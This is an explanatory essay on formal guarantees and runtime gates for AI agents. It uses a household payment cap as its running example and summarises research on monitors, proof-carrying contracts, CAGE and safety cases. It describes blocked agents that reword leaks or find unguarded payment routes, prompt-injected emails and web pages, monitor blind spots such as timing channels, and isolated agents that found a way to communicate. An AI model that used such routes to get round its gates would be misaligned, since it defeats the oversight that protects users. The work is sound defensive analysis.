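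### Why logs from an ungated agent can mislead

Replay experiments by Zhao, Xu and colleagues showed that developers can't always predict a gate's effect from old logs, because the agent may try something else after a block. Ray describes two systems with identical judge scores and identical logs from running without a gate. After a block, one stops and the other proposes a new violation. A developer couldn't tell from the old logs which system they had.

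Ray also ran a small agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes without a gate and again with each of two gates.

| | No gate | Gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge | Gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 45 | 4 | 30 |
| Share of actions blocked | – | 78% | 12% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The first gate stopped most attacks, but mainly by blocking most actions. The second gate's effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance. In a separate comparison of 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the first gate and 5 only with it. For the second gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking caused some attacks to succeed that would otherwise have failed, although some of these differences could be ordinary variation between runs.

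Retries don't weaken the cap's guarantee, because the gate checks every attempt the same way. A fallible judge may miss a leak on any retry, so the risk grows with each one. If the judge misses 5 percent of leaks and its errors are independent, an assistant that rewords a blocked email ten times has a 40 percent chance of sending it. The household can reduce this risk by making the assistant ask the user after the first block.

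A blocked agent may also cause a harm that no rule covers. If the gate stops a payment to the plumber, the agent might ask the user's sister to pay instead. Developers can find such responses only by testing the agent with the gate on.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee for the cap holds only if every payment passes through the gate, the gate's code is correct, the rule is the right one, and the gate's records are accurate.

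In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) examine the first assumption for agents that look for security flaws in websites. Their contracts list the permitted targets, kinds of action, budgets and recipients of reports. They prove that if a monitor checks every relevant action before it runs, the actions it allows obey the contract whatever the model does. They checked the core of the proof with the proof assistant Lean. In their example, a web page contains hidden instructions to send the agent's findings to an attacker. The monitor blocks the request because the attacker's address isn't on the permitted list, so it doesn't have to recognise the attack.

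The proof covers only what the monitor can detect. A monitor for low-level network traffic can't tell whether an encrypted request reads a page or submits a form. David and colleagues also exclude secrets hidden in the content of a permitted message or in the timing of requests. For the household, an unmonitored route could be a second payment tool or a bank password saved in the browser. Developers shouldn't take it for granted that every route is monitored, since the 1,200 OpenAI agents that found a way to communicate in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated.

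Even if the rule is correct, an error in the gate's code can let through payments the rule forbids. Suppose two $600 invoices from the same plumber arrive at once. If the gate checks both payments before recording either, each appears to bring the total to $600, so the gate approves both and the plumber receives $1,200. To prevent this, the gate has to check and record one payment before checking the next.

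### Obeying a contract and being safe

The other two assumptions concern the relation between the gate's rules and the world. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) works out this relation for a system in which the agent has to justify each action with a mathematical proof. A program called the Airlock derives the statement to prove from the agreed contract, a model of what each tool can do, and what the agent can currently see. The Airlock carries out the action only if a proof checker accepts the agent's proof. Finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one, so the agent does the difficult work, but nobody has to trust it.

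In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows the passport to go only to the consulate, and requires every hotel to have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so there is no valid proof that the booking meets the contract, and the Airlock refuses it. The agent asks for a rating, gets a 5, and books a different hotel with an 8. Later, the agent receives a malicious email with instructions to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock refuses that too.

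Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold at every moment, even if the agent is malicious. But they point out that a payment recorded as within budget may incur additional fees. If the household's assistant pays a plumber $980 and the bank adds a $35 fee, the gate records $980 while $1,015 leaves the account. The assistant has obeyed the contract even though the household has lost more than it meant to allow.

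Ciliberto and colleagues add two conditions that, together with obeying the contract, ensure safety. The first, fidelity, requires the records to remain a true description of the world. Whether a record remains true depends on what it means. "The hotel confirmed the booking at 3 pm" remains true after a cancellation, but "the room is booked" does not. The second condition, adequacy, requires that the world be safe in the intended sense whenever the records are true and satisfy the contract.

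For fees, the gate can reserve the largest amount that each payment could cost and count the reservation towards the cap. Then

actual spending ≤ reserved amount ≤ cap

The second inequality follows from the gate's code, but the first depends on the bank refusing any charge above the reservation. The household still relies on an assumption, but it can now ask the bank for evidence that the assumption holds.

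No proof can show that people have written down what they want. In another example from Ciliberto and colleagues, a contract requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. They suggest having an agent search for unwanted outcomes that the contract permits, so that the parties can correct it before signing. They haven't yet measured how often agents can find the necessary proofs in time or how much useful work those agents complete, so the method's practical drawbacks are unknown.

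### When the records may be wrong

A gate can also allow for limited errors in its records. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) presents a gate that permits an action only if it would be safe under every plausible correction of the record. In the paper's main tests, a plausible correction changes at most one label, such as the source of a score, and moves the numbers by up to 0.10.

In one example, an agent wants to approve a transaction with a risk score of 0.46, labelled as coming from a credit check. The limit is 0.60 for credit checks and 0.52 for sanctions screening. If only the score is wrong, it could be as high as 0.56, which is still below 0.60. If only the label is wrong, the limit could be 0.52, which is still above 0.46. But if both are wrong, the score could be 0.56 and exceed the 0.52 limit. The transaction would be approved if the two kinds of error were checked separately,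 but CAGE sends it to a person.

Delattre and colleagues compared CAGE with an ordinary gate that assumes the record is correct. In a sample of 10,000 decisions based on real card transactions, 6,032 were safe as recorded but unsafe under some plausible correction to the record. The ordinary gate allowed all of them, and CAGE allowed none when it could check the written policy directly.

This caution reduces how much the agent can do alone. On ordinary traffic, CAGE allowed 57 percent of decisions in the card data and 46 percent in telemetry data. When developers have no written policy, they must train a model to imitate one, and the stricter versions of CAGE then allowed only 2 to 14 percent of decisions. In the card-data tests, these trained versions allowed between 6.5 and 37 percent of the actions that were safe under every plausible correction. They can also make mistakes if the model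 has learned the policy badly. In one test, 8.2 percent of the actions a trained version allowed were unsafe under some plausible correction.

The guarantee also fails if errors exceed the expected limit, though the proof remains correct for errors within it. In the card data, numbers drifted beyond the 0.10 limit after about 10 seconds. As Delattre and colleagues let the gate use older records, the rate at which the whole system allowed unsafe actions rose from 1.8 to 7.1 percent. The certificate covers only one decision at a time, so it doesn't cover a series of payments that add up to a breach.

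### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this kind of reasoning to AI systems in general, including highly capable ones. Their approach has three parts:

- A **safety specification** describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A **world model** describes how the system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
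- A **verifier** provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

In the household example, the specification could be the cap, and the world model could describe how the bank processes payments and charges fees. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where the model can't be exact, it must overestimate the range of possible effects.

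Some researchers argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence that an AI agent won't take harmful actions. For example, developers evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The researchers also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade once engineers better understood the theory behind them.

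In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) replies that structural engineers use their models to make estimates, not to prove that a bridge will stand. Proofs apply to symbols, so a proof about the physical world is only as good as the model that links the symbols to the world. Dickson's example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its software, but they had no proof that it would land safely or that a transistor wouldn't fail. According to one analysis Dickson cites, programming faults account for only about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

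Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model and that the necessary data don't exist. To predict exactly whether a new virus would harm people, we would have to simulate the human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated a single, deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes. In 2024, mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds estimates that the biology would take something like a thousand years of progress. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes formally verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

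Supporters have two main replies. Martinez Suñe points out that the proposal doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because a specification can limit the probability of harm instead. A reader of Dickson's essay adds that many of the proposed proofs are narrower than Dickson suggests. For example, developers could try to prove that a DNA synthesiser can't make listed pathogens, and that proof wouldn't require simulating the human body.

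The second reply is convincing for machines with a clear list of forbidden outputs, but it doesn't cover pathogens that nobody has listed. The first reply helps less, because a bound on probability also depends on the world model. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, asks how anyone could build a model of human psychology cautious enough to show that an AI system won't exploit it. Until someone can, Dickson's objection holds for harms that depend on how people or other living things respond. It is much weaker against the household's cap, because there the world model only has to describe a bank ledger with published fees.

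### What undecidability rules out

A gate can enforce one cap without predicting everything an AI will do or making it meet every safety requirement. Some critics argue that mathematics makes guarantees about AI impossible. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider uses results on incomputability, among others, to argue that complete control of advanced AI is unattainable, but defines complete control as both predicting everything the AI will do and having it meet every safety requirement.

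More specifically, David and colleagues show that no program can decide, for every tool written in a general-purpose programming language, whether the tool will ever attempt a forbidden action. For any program, someone could write a tool that runs it and then attempts a forbidden payment if the program finishes. A checker that could decide whether this tool ever attempts the payment could therefore decide whether the original program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve this problem, known as the halting problem, in general.

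This rules out a checker that is always right about every tool. It leaves several options:

- A cautious checker can approve only tools that it can prove safe and reject some safe ones by mistake.
- Developers can write tools in a restricted language for which the question is decidable.
- A gate can let an unknown tool run in a sealed environment and check each action as the tool attempts it, without predicting anything.

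Ray finds a similar boundary for the rules themselves. If rules can use two counters that go up and down and test them for zero, no program can always tell whether a set of rules would ever block anything. If the counters only go up and the rules compare them with fixed numbers, a program can always find the answer, although it may take a long time. The household's cap and revocation rules are of this second kind. A cap that subtracted refunds from the day's total would not be, so Ray's method for analysing rules in advance would not apply to it, although a gate could still enforce it.

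### Combining tests and guarantees

Developers can combine tests and guarantees in a safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and before release.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) build safety cases from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so they divide it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. They also record defeaters, or reasons to doubt the case. Some defeaters suggest that a claim is false, such as a bank statement showing that a plumber received $1,200 in one day. Others weaken the support for a claim, such as finding that testers examined only one of two payment tools.

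Part of the household's safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Main support | What tests still need to check |
|---|---|---|
| No recipient gets more than $1,000 in a day. | Proof about the gate | Other routes for money, simultaneous payments, and the gate's totals against bank statements |
| Nothing goes out after the user revokes access. | Proof about the gate | Emails and payments scheduled before the revocation |
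| Personal data seldom reaches unlisted recipients. | Calibrated judge | The judge's miss rate on new examples, including attacks |
| The assistant seldom pays fraudulent invoices below the cap. | Tests | The harm rate in realistic episodes and under attack |

The gate that enforces the daily payment cap greatly reduces what testers have to cover. Without it, they would have to consider every email that might lead to a payment. If they inspect the code and find that the gate's decision depends only on the day's total and the new amount, they can test every combination of the two up to $1,000. Counted in cents, there are about 10 billion combinations, which would take less than three hours to test at a million checks per second. Testers would still need to check separately that the gate rejects larger amounts and keeps its totals correctly.

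The remaining risk is that one of the assumptions is wrong. Suppose the household puts the chance of an unguarded payment route at 1 percent, of an error in the gate's code at 0.5 percent, and of a serious mismatch between its records and the bank's at 0.5 percent. If these are the only ways for the guarantee to fail, the chance that it fails is at most their sum, 2 percent. A week spent looking for unguarded payment routes could reduce that figure much more than thousands more ordinary episodes, which might hardly change it because few of them would involve an unusual route.

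Ciliberto and colleagues recommend recording whether the parties prove each assumption, make someone responsible for it, reduce the risk through tests or monitoring, or knowingly accept the risk. The record also shows what to check again after a change. If the bank introduces a new fee, the household has to review its argument about the cap. If the developer replaces the model, the proof about the gate still applies, but testers have to measure again how often the assistant pays fraudulent invoices and check that the new model can't find a way around the gate.
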